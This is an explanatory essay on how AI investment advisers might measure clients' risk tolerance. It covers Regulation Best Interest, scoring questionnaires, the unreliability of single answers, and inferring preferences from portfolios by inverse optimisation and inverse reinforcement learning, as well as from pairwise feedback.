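Brokers must follow Regulation Best Interest when they recommend a transaction or strategy to a retail customer. The rule's text, *Regulation best interest* in the eCFR, includes risk tolerance, time horizon and need for cash in the customer's investment profile. The broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in that customer's best interest. But the SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* guide says the rule creates no duty to monitor the account afterwards. An adviser with a continuing relationship will generally need to update the client's profile, for instance when the client retires.

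None of this law is specific to AI. The SEC withdrew a proposed rule on predictive data analytics, which focused on conflicts of interest. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, examiners will probably turn to the duty of care instead and ask whether an adviser understood, tested and supervised the tool. The commentary also reports that a senior SEC official has asked whether an AI agent might itself need to register.

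### From answers to a portfolio

The rules specify what to find out but let the firm decide how to score the answers. A typical questionnaire works much like the invented one below, in which each answer earns one to five points. The two clients are the speculating retired man and the nervous thirty-year-old described earlier.

| Question | What it measures | Retired man | Thirty-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
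| When will you need the money? | Capacity | 1 | 5 |
| How secure is your other income? | Capacity | 1 | 5 |
| How many months of spending do you hold in cash? | Capacity | 2 | 4 |
| What would you do if your portfolio fell 20% in a month? | Willingness | 5 | 1 |
| Which range of yearly results would you choose? | Willingness | 5 | 1 |
| How much financial risk do you like to take? | Willingness | 4 | 2 |
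| Total | Both, merged | 18 | 18 |

The firm then converts the total score into a percentage to hold in stocks. Suppose a score of 6–10 means 20% in stocks, 11–15 means 40%, 16–20 means 60%, 21–25 means 80%, and anything higher means 100%. Both clients get 60%. If stocks fall by 40%, each loses 24% of their portfolio, which the retired man can't afford and the thirty-year-old probably can't tolerate.

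When the firm adds up the points, a surplus of willingness can make up for a lack of capacity, or the reverse, but "can and are willing" requires both. A firm could come closer to that standard by keeping two subtotals and using the lower one, which here is 4 out of 15 for each client and would put both in the most cautious portfolio. That may be too cautious for the thirty-year-old, whose fear might ease after she has lived through a market fall or two. An adviser could raise this with her, but no conversation will increase the retired man's capacity. The adviser can't tell the two clients apart by their totals, which are both 18.

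The bands also let a small change in a client's answers cause a large change in the implied γ. None of the questions is about γ, but each portfolio corresponds to a value of it. With the return and volatility assumed earlier, γ is about 3.9 for a portfolio with 40% in stocks and about 2.6 for one with 60%. A client with 15 points who raises a single answer by one point moves from one portfolio to the other.

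### What happens when researchers check the answers

An investor risks no money by writing that they would buy more after a 20% fall. Charles Holt and Susan Laury tested how much real stakes affect choices in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). Their participants made ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about the average payment would choose the safer lottery four times and then switch to the riskier one.

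With real payments on this scale, participants chose the safer lottery 5.2 times on average. When Holt and Laury multiplied the prizes by 20 and paid them, the average rose to 6.0, and at 90 times it reached 7.2. When the same large prizes were hypothetical, the average stayed at about five. Glenn Harrison and colleagues objected that everyone had faced the small prizes first, so the order of the tasks might explain the increase. Holt and Laury removed the order effect in a 2005 experiment, and caution again rose with real stakes but hardly at all with hypothetical ones.

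This suggests that clients look bolder in a questionnaire than they would be with their savings at stake. The size of the error remains unknown, because the participants could only win money, while a client can also lose it. A designer also can't take γ directly from such a task. Six safe choices correspond to a γ between 0.41 and 0.68 if utility applies to the prize money alone. With a γ of 0.5, the stock-share formula would put 309% of the client's wealth in stocks, with about two-thirds of that investment borrowed.

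In *Assessing Risk Tolerance* (2003), Kenneth Yook and Robert Everett gave six investment firms' questionnaires to the same group of just over a hundred part-time MBA students. The average correlation between the scores from two questionnaires was about 0.56. If scores follow a bell curve and two such firms each divide the same clients into a cautious half and a bold half, they will disagree about roughly 31% of them, and those clients will get a different kind of portfolio depending on which firm they choose. Business students are not typical savers, but they probably understand the questions better than most.

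Results disagree more when the methods are less alike. In *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle* (2017), Andreas Pedroni, Renato Frey and colleagues tested 1,507 people with six behavioural methods. One was a list of lottery choices, and another had participants pump up a virtual balloon that earned more as it grew but could burst. Someone who ranked as a risk-taker by one method often did not by another. Fitting prospect theory to the choices did not resolve the disagreement, because the same person's estimated parameters also changed from method to method.

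A companion paper by Frey, Pedroni and others found that, across 39 measures from the same project, people's descriptions of their own risk-taking agreed with each other much better than the behavioural tasks did. The descriptions also pointed to a general disposition that was fairly stable over time. This gives some reason to question ESMA's preference for concrete scenarios over self-assessment. However, ESMA's guidelines are concerned with clients who overrate themselves, and such clients can still give very consistent answers.

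In *Imputing Risk Tolerance From Survey Responses* (2008), Miles Kimball, Claudia Sahm and Matthew Shapiro tried to measure the error in the answers directly, using a question from the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans. Respondents imagine that they have a job with a secure income for life, and can swap it for one with an even chance of doubling that income or cutting it by a third. The interviewer then raises the possible cut to half for those who accept, or lowers it to a fifth for those who refuse.

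Under constant relative risk aversion, each reply puts γ in a range. A person who accepts the possible cut of a third but refuses the cut of half has a γ between 1 and 2. A person who accepts only the cut of a fifth has a γ between 2 and about 3.8. Under the stock-share formula, that range corresponds to holding anywhere from 41% to 77% in stocks. Nearly two-thirds of respondents in the first wave refused every gamble, which shows only that their γ was above about 3.8.

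Even these wide ranges are unreliable for any one person. Some respondents answered the question again in a later wave, so Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro could separate the part of their answers that persisted from the part that did not. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports their estimate that response error accounts for more of the variation in answers than true differences in risk tolerance do.

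### The same question, asked twice

Bakshi and colleagues put together two public datasets in which people answered the same risk question twice. The larger comes from Survey of Consumer Finances interviews with American households in 2007 and again in 2009. The question offers four statements, from willingness to take substantial risks for substantial returns down to "Not willing to take any financial risks". Because the question can cover a couple's joint attitude, the researchers kept only the 3,712 households in which the same person answered both times.

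The correlation between the two sets of answers (the retest reliability) was 0.47. Of these people, 41% chose a different statement the second time, though only 7.5% moved by two or more levels. Younger people changed their answers more often. In the subset with at least $5,000 in financial assets, 53% of people under 40 did so, compared with 34% of those aged 60 and over.

The second dataset is a retest from the Basel-Berlin Risk Study, the project behind the balloon and lottery results. Participants rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, and again six months later. Among the 109 people in the Berlin retest, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.54. A third of them changed their rating by at least two points, and one in six by three or more. Adding the Basel participants brings the sample to 171 people and the correlation to 0.57.

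A retest reliability of 0.5 would be unacceptable in a bathroom scale. The firm in the example above reduces the problem by adding up six answers, but many services rely heavily on a single answer, as do language models that give advice.

### How much weight one answer deserves

Classical test theory, the branch of statistics behind most psychological testing, treats a client's answer x as her true attitude to risk t plus random noise. The reliability ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from true attitudes. The retest correlation, between clients' answers on two occasions, estimates it. Facts an adviser knows, such as age, income and wealth, also partly predict the answer. R² is the share of the variation in answers that those facts predict, and m is the answer they predict for this client.

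The best simple estimate of her attitude starts from m and moves part of the way towards what she said:

estimate of t = m + λ × (x − m), where λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

This is Truman Kelley's true-score estimate, adjusted for the facts. The facts explain R² of the variation in answers, leaving 1 − R². λ is the share of that remainder that reflects real differences in attitude, which account for ρ − R². The rest is noise.

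In the American panel ρ is 0.47 and R² is 0.21, so λ is 0.26/0.79, or about 0.33. The four statements can be numbered from 1 for no risk to 4 for substantial risk. If a client's age and finances predict a 2, the best estimate is 2.33 when she answers 3 and 2.66 when she answers 4. If a firm shifts a client's portfolio by 20 percentage points for each level, an answer one level above the prediction would justify a shift of less than 7 points.

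A λ of 0.33 also means that the client's answer removes little uncertainty. It shrinks the typical error in guessing her attitude from the facts alone by only about 18%. With no facts to go on, R² is zero and λ equals ρ. An adviser would then give the Basel-Berlin rating a weight of 0.57, which is higher only because the adviser has no other information.

The estimate also treats the four statements as evenly spaced, though they may not be. When Bakshi and colleagues instead treated the answers as rough readings of a continuous scale, λ rose to 0.40.

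Asking more questions helps if the errors in the answers are independent. Averaging the answers to three equally good questions would then raise the reliability from 0.47 to about 0.73 and λ to roughly 0.6. But someone who answers all three in the same bad mood will make similar errors on each. Spreading the questions over several weeks should work better, though few people opening an account would tolerate the delay.

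The formula corrects only for noise. If a client always overstates her willingness to take risks because the losses are imaginary, her answers will be consistent and will look reliable on a retest. Holt and Laury's result is a reason to worry about this kind of error, which no value of λ can remove.

Averaging can also overrule a client who meant what she said. Suppose the facts predict a 2 and she answers 1, meaning she will take no financial risk. The estimate is 1.67, and an agent that relied on it would buy some stocks for a person who had refused them. Bakshi and colleagues point out that this corrects a client whose answer was a slip but overrides one whose caution is real, and that one answer isn't enough to tell which she is. Her willingness to take risk, unlike her income, is hers to state. It seems better to treat an outright refusal as binding until someone has asked her about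 it, and to use averaging only for differences in degree.

### When the client really has changed

Some of the changed answers may reflect real changes in how much risk people wanted. Between 2007 and 2009 many Americans lost jobs, homes or a large part of their savings, and some had good reason to want less risk. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales surveyed clients of an Italian bank before and after the crisis and found that even those who had lost no money had become more cautious. If some of the American changes were also real, treating them all as noise makes 0.47 an underestimate of the answer's reliability, and λ should be higher.

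The average answer in the American panel barely moved, from 1.72 to 1.83 on the four-level scale, so the crisis did not push everyone in one direction, though real changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. The Basel-Berlin retest is more useful for separating noise from real change because it took place after only six months, with no crisis in between. Its single financial rating had a reliability of 0.57, and questions about risk-taking in the same study averaged 0.68. If the American question is similarly reliable over a short period, 60% to 80% of the variance in its changes was noise, and λ is between 0.46 and 0.59.

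The figure used here comes from a different question asked in different countries, and a few of the six-month changes may have been real. But these objections don't come close to justifying taking each answer at face value. Even a reliability of 0.8, higher than any Bakshi and colleagues knew of for a single question, gives a λ of only 0.75.

A salesperson may encourage a client to revise her risk profile, even though her appetite for risk hasn't changed, so that a product she could not otherwise buy counts as suitable. ESMA therefore suggests that firms check for profiles that change too often, or in the days just before a recommended purchase.

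A client may also want her agent to ignore a real change in her risk aversion. Suppose a crash frightens her and her γ rises from 3 to 6. The formula halves her share in stocks, so the agent sells after prices have fallen. If her fear fades by the following spring, the agent buys back, perhaps at higher prices. A more reliable questionnaire could not settle whether the agent should use her γ from when she is frightened or from when she is calm.

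### Preferences that form during the question

The true-score formula assumes that an attitude t exists before anyone asks about it. Some psychologists doubt this. They think people often have no preference about an unfamiliar choice until they are asked, and then work one out from whatever the question brings to mind.

In a classic 1971 study, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with similar average payments. One bet had a high chance of a small prize and the other had a small chance of a large prize. People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 did so every time they had chosen the safer bet, and random mistakes would not lean so heavily in one direction. Their explanation is that people focus on the odds when choosing and on the size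 of the prize when pricing.

Something similar happens with retirement savings. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler, in *Risk Aversion or Myopia?* (1999), asked university employees to divide their retirement money between stocks and bonds. Those who saw a chart of one-year returns put about 40% in stocks, while those who saw the same investments' returns over thirty years put in about 90%. Under the earlier assumptions, changing the chart lowered the implied γ from 3.9 to 1.7. Pedroni and colleagues interpret their own results similarly, suggesting that people may construct risk preferences as researchers elicit them.

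Clients probably have a rough and fairly lasting inclination to be cautious or bold compared with other people, but the wording of the question does much to determine the number they give. If they had no attitude to risk until someone asked, as the strongest version of this view holds, we would not expect their answers to correlate at 0.54 when retested after six months, or a general disposition to show up across dozens of differently worded questions. A questionnaire can therefore rank clients tolerably well and still be a poor source for the exact γ that the formula needs.

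Averaging more answers to one question would not fix this, because the wording affects all of them in the same way. The designer has to choose a presentation, and that choice partly determines the client's γ. It can sensibly depend on the client. A saver who will leave her pension alone for thirty years has reason to look at thirty-year returns, while one who checks her balance every week and might sell after a bad year should probably see the one-year chart.

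## Inferring risk appetite from past portfolios

A client who already invests has made choices about risk with her own money, and several researchers have tried to infer her risk appetite from those choices. They assume that her portfolio was close to optimal for her, then calculate which objective would have made it so. Inverse optimisation estimates the parameters of an optimisation problem, such as γ, while inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward function behind a series of decisions.

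### Running the stock-share formula backwards

Rearranging the stock-share formula w = μ/(γσ²) gives γ = μ/(wσ²). Suppose a client has 60% of her money in a stock fund whose volatility is 18%. If she expects the fund to return 5% more than cash, her γ is 0.05/(0.6 × 0.0324), or about 2.6. If she expects only 3% more, it is about 1.5. A cautious investor who expects high returns can therefore hold the same portfolio as a less cautious one who expects low returns. Only the ratio of μ to γ can be inferred from their holdings, so the effect of their beliefs about returns can't be separated from that of their risk appetite.

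This does no harm if the agent only copies what the client already does. An agent that assumes she expected 5% will infer a γ of 2.6, apply its own forecast of 5%, and return her to 60% in stocks. But she may have hired it because its forecasts are better than hers. If she expected 3%, her γ is 1.5, and at the agent's forecast she should have 100% in stocks. If she expected 8%, her γ is about 4.1 and she should have 37.5%. In both cases the agent mistakes her forecasting error for a risk preference and keeps her at 60%.

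Portfolios at the limits are even less informative. If a client holds only stocks and cannot borrow to buy more, then at an expected excess return of 5%, her portfolio is consistent with any γ up to about 1.5. If she holds no stocks, no finite γ is consistent with her portfolio unless she expects stocks to do no better than cash. She may also hold none because she never considered buying any.

### Inverse portfolio optimisation

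Yu, Wang and Dong (2020), in *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization*, extended the calculation to portfolios of many assets. Two of them worked at the asset manager Vanguard. They assume that the investor picks the portfolio weights x that minimise:

½ xᵀQx − r cᵀx

Here xᵀQx is the portfolio's variance, cᵀx is its expected return, and r is risk tolerance, which equals 1/γ. The weights add up to one and cannot be negative. The method then estimates r as follows:

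1. From past prices, calculate how the assets move together (Q) and set each asset's expected return in c to its historical average.
2. Start with a guess for r.
3. When a new portfolio y arrives, choose the new r that minimises ½(r − previous r)² + (s/√t) × ‖y − x‖². The last factor is the sum of squared differences between the observed weights y and the weights x that would be optimal for r. The number s sets the speed of learning, and t counts the portfolios so far.
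4. Repeat for each later portfolio, which gives a series of estimates over time.

The third step balances fitting the new portfolio against staying near the old estimate. It is slow because x is the solution to an optimisation problem. It took about 80 seconds for a portfolio of 500 assets and over 1,000 seconds for one of more than 1,000. For large funds, Yu and colleagues therefore grouped the holdings into 11 industry sectors or five statistical factors.

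They first generated portfolios from known values of r and recovered those values almost perfectly. This checks the algebra, since they used the same model and expected returns to generate the portfolios and to recover r.

In the next, harder test, an in-house reinforcement learning system managed nine portfolios, each with 10, 50 or 100 stocks and a target return of 10%, 20% or 30% a year. It produced 425 daily allocations for each portfolio from April 2019 to December 2020, using a more complicated objective that spanned many periods. The inference method generally assigned a higher r to portfolios with higher targets, but three of the nine estimates swung widely around the March 2020 crash.

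It also tended to assign a lower r to portfolios with more stocks. Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a numerical side effect of spreading the weights more thinly. A client who replaced ten stocks with a hundred could therefore seem to have become more cautious even if her attitude to risk had not changed.

The last test used the quarterly holdings of seven mutual funds. Ranking the funds by average estimated risk tolerance gave mostly the same order as ranking them by β. The estimates for two S&P 500 index funds ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 over time, even though the managers of such funds copy the index and don't decide how much risk to take. That range is equivalent to γ falling from 5 to 2, or the share in stocks rising from 31% to 77% under the stock-share formula. The changes must have come from the price data or the estimation, and a client's estimate could change for the same reasons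 when their risk appetite had not.

All these estimates depend on c, the historical average returns. In *Robo-Advising* (2021), Wang and Yu tried to infer the investor's expected returns as well. Because r and c appear in the problem only as the product rc, doubling r and halving every expected return leaves the best portfolio unchanged. A solver designed for such problems often stalled even on toy examples, so Wang and Yu settled on estimating c with r fixed, then r with c fixed, before moving on to the next portfolio.

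Alternating produces an answer but cannot determine which of the equally good answers is true. The estimated portfolio return varied with the initial guess for r. Because asset managers face strict limits on disclosing client data, Wang and Yu used S&P 500 weights instead. They inferred that investors as a whole expected to earn between 14.5% and 18% a year, which is high for a typical investor.

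They then gave the inferred return as a target to a deep reinforcement learning agent, which traded daily to reach it with as little variance as possible. Between April 2016 and February 2021, the agent had a higher Sharpe ratio than two conventional mean-variance strategies at all six portfolio sizes tested. It also had the largest maximum drawdown at every size, between 41% and 43%, so a client who cared most about drawdown would have preferred either alternative. The test involved no client, so it could not show whether the inferred preferences were right.

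### An adviser that pays to ask

A client's existing portfolio may be years old, but an adviser can ask her to choose again under present conditions. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) describes an automated adviser that asks only when the answer seems worth her time. Each month, the adviser either selects a mix of stocks and cash itself or asks the client to select one, which costs her κ. The paper sets κ at 0.08% of the account, based on an hour's income and an average balance of $37,500.

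The market moves between three states with low, medium and high volatility, and the client can have a different risk aversion in each. The procedure is simple:

1. Set a quota of questions for each market state.
2. If the current state's quota is not yet full, ask the client to choose. Work out the risk-aversion coefficient that would make her choice optimal, and add it to the average for that state.
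3. Once the quota is full, stop asking in that state and choose the best portfolio for the average coefficient.

The client makes mistakes. In the main simulation, the coefficient behind each of her choices can be up to 3 above or below her true one, which lies between 2.2 and 8.3. (This coefficient is half of γ, because the formula omits the factor of one half.) The number of questions that is certain to be enough is:

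1 + 4v / (δ × g²)

Here, v is the variance of her mistakes, g is the gap between neighbouring coefficients and δ is the acceptable chance of picking the wrong one. With v at 3.1, g at 0.1 and δ at 5%, the expression gives about 24,800 questions for each market state, which would take about two thousand years at one question a month.

Alsabah and colleagues describe such bounds as very conservative. They used five questions per state, and within two years the adviser did almost as well as one that knew the client's true preferences from the start. Its estimate of those preferences could still be imprecise, because five answers leave the coefficient with a standard error of about 0.8. In the medium market, a client who should have 41% in stocks would get between 35% and 48% about two-thirds of the time.

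Performance hardly suffers because small departures from the best portfolio matter little. In the model, an error of seven percentage points costs this client about 0.004% a month, while a question costs 0.08%. The adviser therefore has good reason to stop asking long before it has a precise estimate of her risk appetite. This result is useful to designers, but it assumes that a mismatch does no harm beyond slightly lowering the client's mean-variance score. If the extra stocks led her to panic and sell in a crash, the error would cost far more.

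Even when questions carried no penalty, the adviser outperformed a client who picked her own portfolio every month, because it averaged out her mistakes. But the result assumes that her choices are correct on average, and that the adviser knows the true probabilities of returns in each state and she bases her choices on them. The second assumption removes the problem of separating her beliefs about returns from her risk preferences. The evidence comes entirely from simulated clients in a simulated market.

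If a client is frightened whenever volatility is high, the separate estimates for each market state also lead the adviser to learn her frightened preferences. It then applies them in the next volatile market without asking her, even if she would not want that when calm.

### Recovering a reward from trading records

A single coefficient may not describe what a client wants. Someone saving for retirement may care about reaching a target, keeping her contributions low and avoiding trading costs. Dixon and Halperin (2020), in *G-Learner and GIRL*, wrote these aims into a reward for each quarter:

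Reward = −contribution − λ × E[(target − next value)²] − trading costs

Target = (1 − ρ) × benchmark + ρ × η × current value

The penalty λ sets how much the investor minds falling short of the target, and η is the quarterly growth she wants from her portfolio, so 1.05 means 5%. The weight ρ determines how far the target follows her own portfolio rather than an outside benchmark, and ω scales the trading costs. Because the squared term also penalises beating the target, Dixon and Halperin suggest setting the target so high that the portfolio rarely exceeds it.

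G-Learner finds a policy for a given set of these numbers. It chooses trades at random around a preferred trade, and pays a penalty for straying from a reference policy. This randomness makes the inverse problem easier, since every trade a client might make has some probability. GIRL, the inverse method, uses it as follows:

1. Collect records of the client's holdings, contributions and trades, together with the expected return of each asset at the time.
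2. Guess the four numbers and use G-Learner to calculate the probability of each trade she made.
3. Adjust the numbers to make her actual trades more probable.
4. Repeat until the numbers settle, which took about 200 rounds in the test.

The test used simulated data. A G-Learner agent managed 99 stocks and a bond over 30 quarters, and GIRL estimated the agent's reward from its trades. *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization with a Financial Goal*, a student thesis by Leukam, Koffi and Djagba (2025), repeated the test with different settings, also on simulated data.

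| Number in the reward | True value, Dixon and Halperin | Recovered | True value, Leukam and colleagues | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ (penalty for missing the target) | 0.001 | 0.000987 | 0.002 | 0.0012 |
| η (desired growth) | 1.01 | 1.0912 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| ρ (weight on own portfolio) | 0.4 | 0.406 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ω (trading costs) | 0.15 | 0.149 | 1.1 | 1.01 |

Dixon and Halperin call their recovered values close to the true ones, which is right for three of the four. The fourth, η, is only 8% too high, but its distance above 1 is the growth the agent wants each quarter. If the printed figure is correct, GIRL inferred that the agent wanted 9% growth a quarter when it wanted 1%, which is 42% a year instead of 4%. The agent's behaviour revealed little about η, probably because most of the target came from a benchmark that itself grew by 50% a year.

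The recovery in the thesis was less accurate, with λ 40% too low, yet the Sharpe ratio was 0.483 with the recovered values and 0.481 with the true ones. Leukam and colleagues treat the differences between recovered and true values partly as a refinement of the reward. For someone trying to find out what a client wants, these differences are errors, and a good Sharpe ratio would have hidden them.

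In both studies, the trades came from the same kind of agent that GIRL assumes. A real client does not calculate her trades with G-Learner, and her expected returns are not available as an input. Real markets are also harder to model than simulated ones. Pippas and colleagues mention variable transaction costs, taxes and unequal access to information among the factors that can cause problems for a method outside the simulator.

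Dixon and Halperin also propose using GIRL to infer the objectives of the best human investors and offering a service that imitates those investors. Clients would then get the investors' risk appetite rather than their own. The investors may also have had better forecasts or more luck than their rivals, and neither is part of a reward function.

### Why behaviour does not determine the reward

Better algorithms and more data would not fully solve this problem. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that if the reward is always zero, every policy is optimal, so a zero reward is consistent with anything a client does.

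For agents like G-Learner, one can write down all the rewards that fit. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the client takes action a in situation s, and π₀(a|s) the probability under the reference policy. The discount factor is d, and k sets how closely she follows her objective. Rearranging Dixon and Halperin's equations gives:

R(s, a) = (1/k) × ln[π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)] + F(s) − d × E[F(next s)]

Watching the client for long enough reveals π but not F, the value she places on being in each situation. Each choice of F gives a different reward that leads to exactly the same behaviour, because whatever F adds in one month, it takes away in the next. The same cancellation made it possible to train an agent on the Sharpe ratio. One choice of F might describe a client who enjoys a high balance every month, and another a client who cares only about her balance on her retirement date.

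This matters when market conditions change, because the last term depends on how likely each next situation is. Two rewards that lead to the same portfolio in today's market can therefore lead to different ones in tomorrow's. GIRL avoids this ambiguity by considering only rewards that fit its four-number formula. If the client's real objective has another form, the method will still return four numbers, and they may look reasonable.

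Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved the general result in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They also showed that a researcher can resolve the ambiguity and recover the reward up to a constant if the same reward guides someone's behaviour under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments.

The client with 60% in stocks shows how a second environment helps. Suppose the interest rate on cash rises by one percentage point and she doesn't change her forecast for stocks, so her expected excess return falls by one point. If it was 5% before the rise, her γ is 2.6 and she should cut her stocks to 48%. If it was 3%, her γ is 1.5 and she should cut them to 40%. Both cases fit her original 60%, but her new holding distinguishes them, provided that she notices the new rate and acts on it.

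Observing a client's portfolios in several market states doesn't help infer her risk aversion if it can differ in each state. The ask-or-act model allows this, so every new state adds another unknown. The model can identify her preferences only because it takes her beliefs as known.

An adviser could also ask the client what return she expects. Her answer would be imprecise, but it would narrow the range for γ, which otherwise has no real limits. If she says 5% and her true expectation is within a percentage point of that, her γ is between 2.1 and 3.1.

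### Whether real holdings are choices

All of these methods assume that the client chose her portfolio, at least approximately, because it suited her, but many people did not. In *How Do Household Portfolio Shares Vary with Age?*, John Ameriks and Stephen Zeldes found that almost half of the participants they followed in a large American retirement system made no active change to their allocations in nine years.

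A neglected portfolio still changes as prices move. Suppose a client puts 60% in stocks and the rest in cash that earns nothing, then never looks at it again. If stocks double, her stock share rises to 75% and the formula's estimate of her γ falls from 2.6 to 2.1. If stocks fall by 40%, her share drops to 47% and the estimate rises to 3.3. An agent that tracked her holdings would infer that she had become bolder in good markets and more cautious in bad ones. Some investors do behave like that, so the mistake would be hard to spot.

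Employers also influence holdings. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement plan. A substantial share kept both the default contribution and the default investment, a cautious money market fund, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. Inverse optimisation would classify these savers as extremely risk-averse.

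People's portfolios also depend on which funds they are offered. In a 2001 paper on naive diversification, Benartzi and Thaler compared a pilots' plan that offered five stock funds and one bond fund with a university plan that offered one stock fund and four bond funds. The pilots had 75% in stocks, which implies a γ of 2.1 under the earlier assumptions, and the university employees had 34%, which implies 4.5. The pilots may have been more willing to take risks, but the menu also affected people's choices when Benartzi and Thaler varied it in experiments.

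An adviser may also see only part of the client's wealth. If the client with 60% in stocks has $100,000 in this account and another $100,000 in savings elsewhere, her overall share in stocks is 30% and her γ is 5.1 rather than 2.6. Even a complete record reflects both risk appetite and risk capacity. A man who keeps his money in cash because he may lose his job next year could still have a high risk appetite.

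Defenders of these methods can reply that if a client is sometimes too bold and sometimes too cautious, many observations will show what she wants on average. This is reasonable for a client who makes many separate decisions, and there is some evidence that people do correct their portfolios. Using records covering every household in Sweden, Laurent Calvet, John Campbell and Paolo Sodini found in *Fight or Flight?* (2009) that households with risky assets reversed, on average, about half of the change in their risky share that came from price movements particular to their own portfolios.

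But averaging requires errors that are independent and not biased in one direction. Sixty monthly statements from an untouched account reflect one decision, so the agent should not count them as sixty. A cautious default biases the estimates for everyone who accepts it toward caution, and more data will only make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

Even unbiased mistakes can mislead the agent if it averages the wrong quantity. Suppose a client wants 60% in stocks but chooses 30% once and 90% another time. Her average share is correct, but the implied values of γ are 5.1 and 1.7, and their average of 3.4 implies a share of 45%. The ask-or-act adviser avoids this problem only because it assumes that her errors cancel out in γ rather than in the share.

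No one has yet tested any of the three methods by inferring real clients' preferences and comparing them with what those clients later choose when they are paying attention. In the meantime, an adviser could give most weight to the occasions when a client clearly made a decision, such as investing an inheritance or selling stocks after a rise to restore their original share of her portfolio. Those are also good moments to ask her what return she expects.

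## Learning from feedback on proposed investments

A client who cannot name her γ may still know which of two investments she prefers. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), which considers how AI agents could take on their users' attitudes to risk, calls learning from such judgements a promising strategy. This strategy is especially useful when people can recognise what they want but could not produce it themselves, as is often the case with portfolios. It also avoids one weakness of learning from past holdings, because the adviser can state the odds of each proposed investment, so the client doesn't have to rely on her own forecast.

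### From choices to a score

The standard technique is reward modelling, which chatbot developers use to turn people's judgements of answers into a reward. For an investor it would have four steps:

1. Show the client two investments. A pays a sure 4% over the year, and B has an even chance of gaining 20% or losing 10%.
2. Record which one she picks, and repeat with other pairs.
3. Fit a score s, so that the investments she picks tend to score higher than the ones she turns down.
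4. Train the agent to choose the investments with the highest scores.

The third step needs a rule that links scores to choices. Designers usually take it from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × [s(A) − s(B)]))

If A and B have the same score, the client picks each one half the time. The further A's score is above B's, the closer the probability of choosing A gets to 1. The number k measures how consistently she follows her scores. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make her actual choices most probable.

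For a chatbot, s is a large neural network that developers fit to many thousands of comparisons from many people. A single client might answer only a few dozen questions, so her score must have very few unknowns. The mean-variance formula has one, γ. B has an average return of 5% and a volatility of 15%, so its score in percentage points is 5 − 1.125γ, while A's is 4. The client should prefer A if her γ is above about 0.9.

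That makes this pair a poor question for most savers, since clients with a γ of 2, 3 or 6 would all pick A. Lowering A's sure return would distinguish between them. A client with γ = 2 is indifferent between A and B when A pays 2.75%, and a client with γ = 3 is indifferent when A pays about 1.6%. A client with γ = 6 would accept a sure loss of up to 1.75% to avoid B.

The fourth step can go wrong even if the score fits every answer. The agent searches through all the portfolios it can buy, including kinds that the client never judged. If every pair she compared involved even chances, her answers give no evidence of how she feels about a 1% chance of losing 30%, the kind of risk that sellers of insurance take to raise their Sharpe ratios. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* raises a related doubt by asking whether the same features explain a listener's taste in rap and in opera. A client's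 choices about a small speculative account may likewise be a poor guide to what she wants for her pension.

### Prospects and results

If the adviser shows the client last year's results instead of the odds, the client will pick a 20% gain over a 4% gain, and a 4% gain over a 10% loss. So will every other client, however cautious, because more money is better than less.

Any score that rises with the return fits these answers perfectly, including the return itself and the logarithm of final wealth. Averaged over B's two outcomes, the return is higher for B than for A (5% to 4%), but the logarithm is slightly higher for A (0.0392 to 0.0385). The agent's caution would then depend on which score the designer happened to use, and the client's answers could not correct a bad choice.

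Results can reveal a little more if the client sees how each investment got there. If two portfolios ended the year with the same balance but one fell by 30% on the way, her choice between them shows whether she minds such falls. She reveals her attitude to uncertain outcomes only when she compares prospects, meaning possible gains and losses with their probabilities, before anyone knows the result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey also found in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) that people judge the same decision more favourably when it happens to turn out well, so a client's rating of last quarter's advice may mostly reflect how the market performed.

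This difficulty also affects preference-trained agents outside finance. In a well-known method from 2017, people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learns a reward from their choices. *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz, 2023) tests whether an agent trained this way acquires its user's attitude to risk. The tests use gridworlds, simple simulated environments in which an agent moves between squares, and the paper identifies two shortcomings. The comparisons may contain no information about risk because of how the method poses them, and the learning algorithm has no explicit notion of risk. The size of the problem is unclear, because the paper is a one-page conference abstract that gives no figures. But a more capable agent would not remove the first shortcoming, which follows from what people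 are comparing.

### Careless answers that look like risk appetite

People sometimes choose carelessly, which can distort the estimate of γ. Suppose a client's true γ is 3. If she chooses carefully, with k = 1, she picks the sure 4% over B about 91% of the time. If she is tired or bored, k might be 0.36, and she picks the sure 4% only 70% of the time. A designer who assumes k is 1 will conclude from the 70% that her γ is about 1.6. Under the stock-share formula, she then gets 94% in stocks instead of 51%.

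If the sure return is 0%, the error goes the other way. She should usually choose B, but when careless she still picks the sure option 36% of the time. The same designer would estimate her γ at about 3.9 and give her 39% in stocks. Careless answers pull the percentages towards 50–50, so the estimate moves towards the γ that makes the two options equally good. The pairs the designer chose therefore determine whether the client looks too bold or too cautious.

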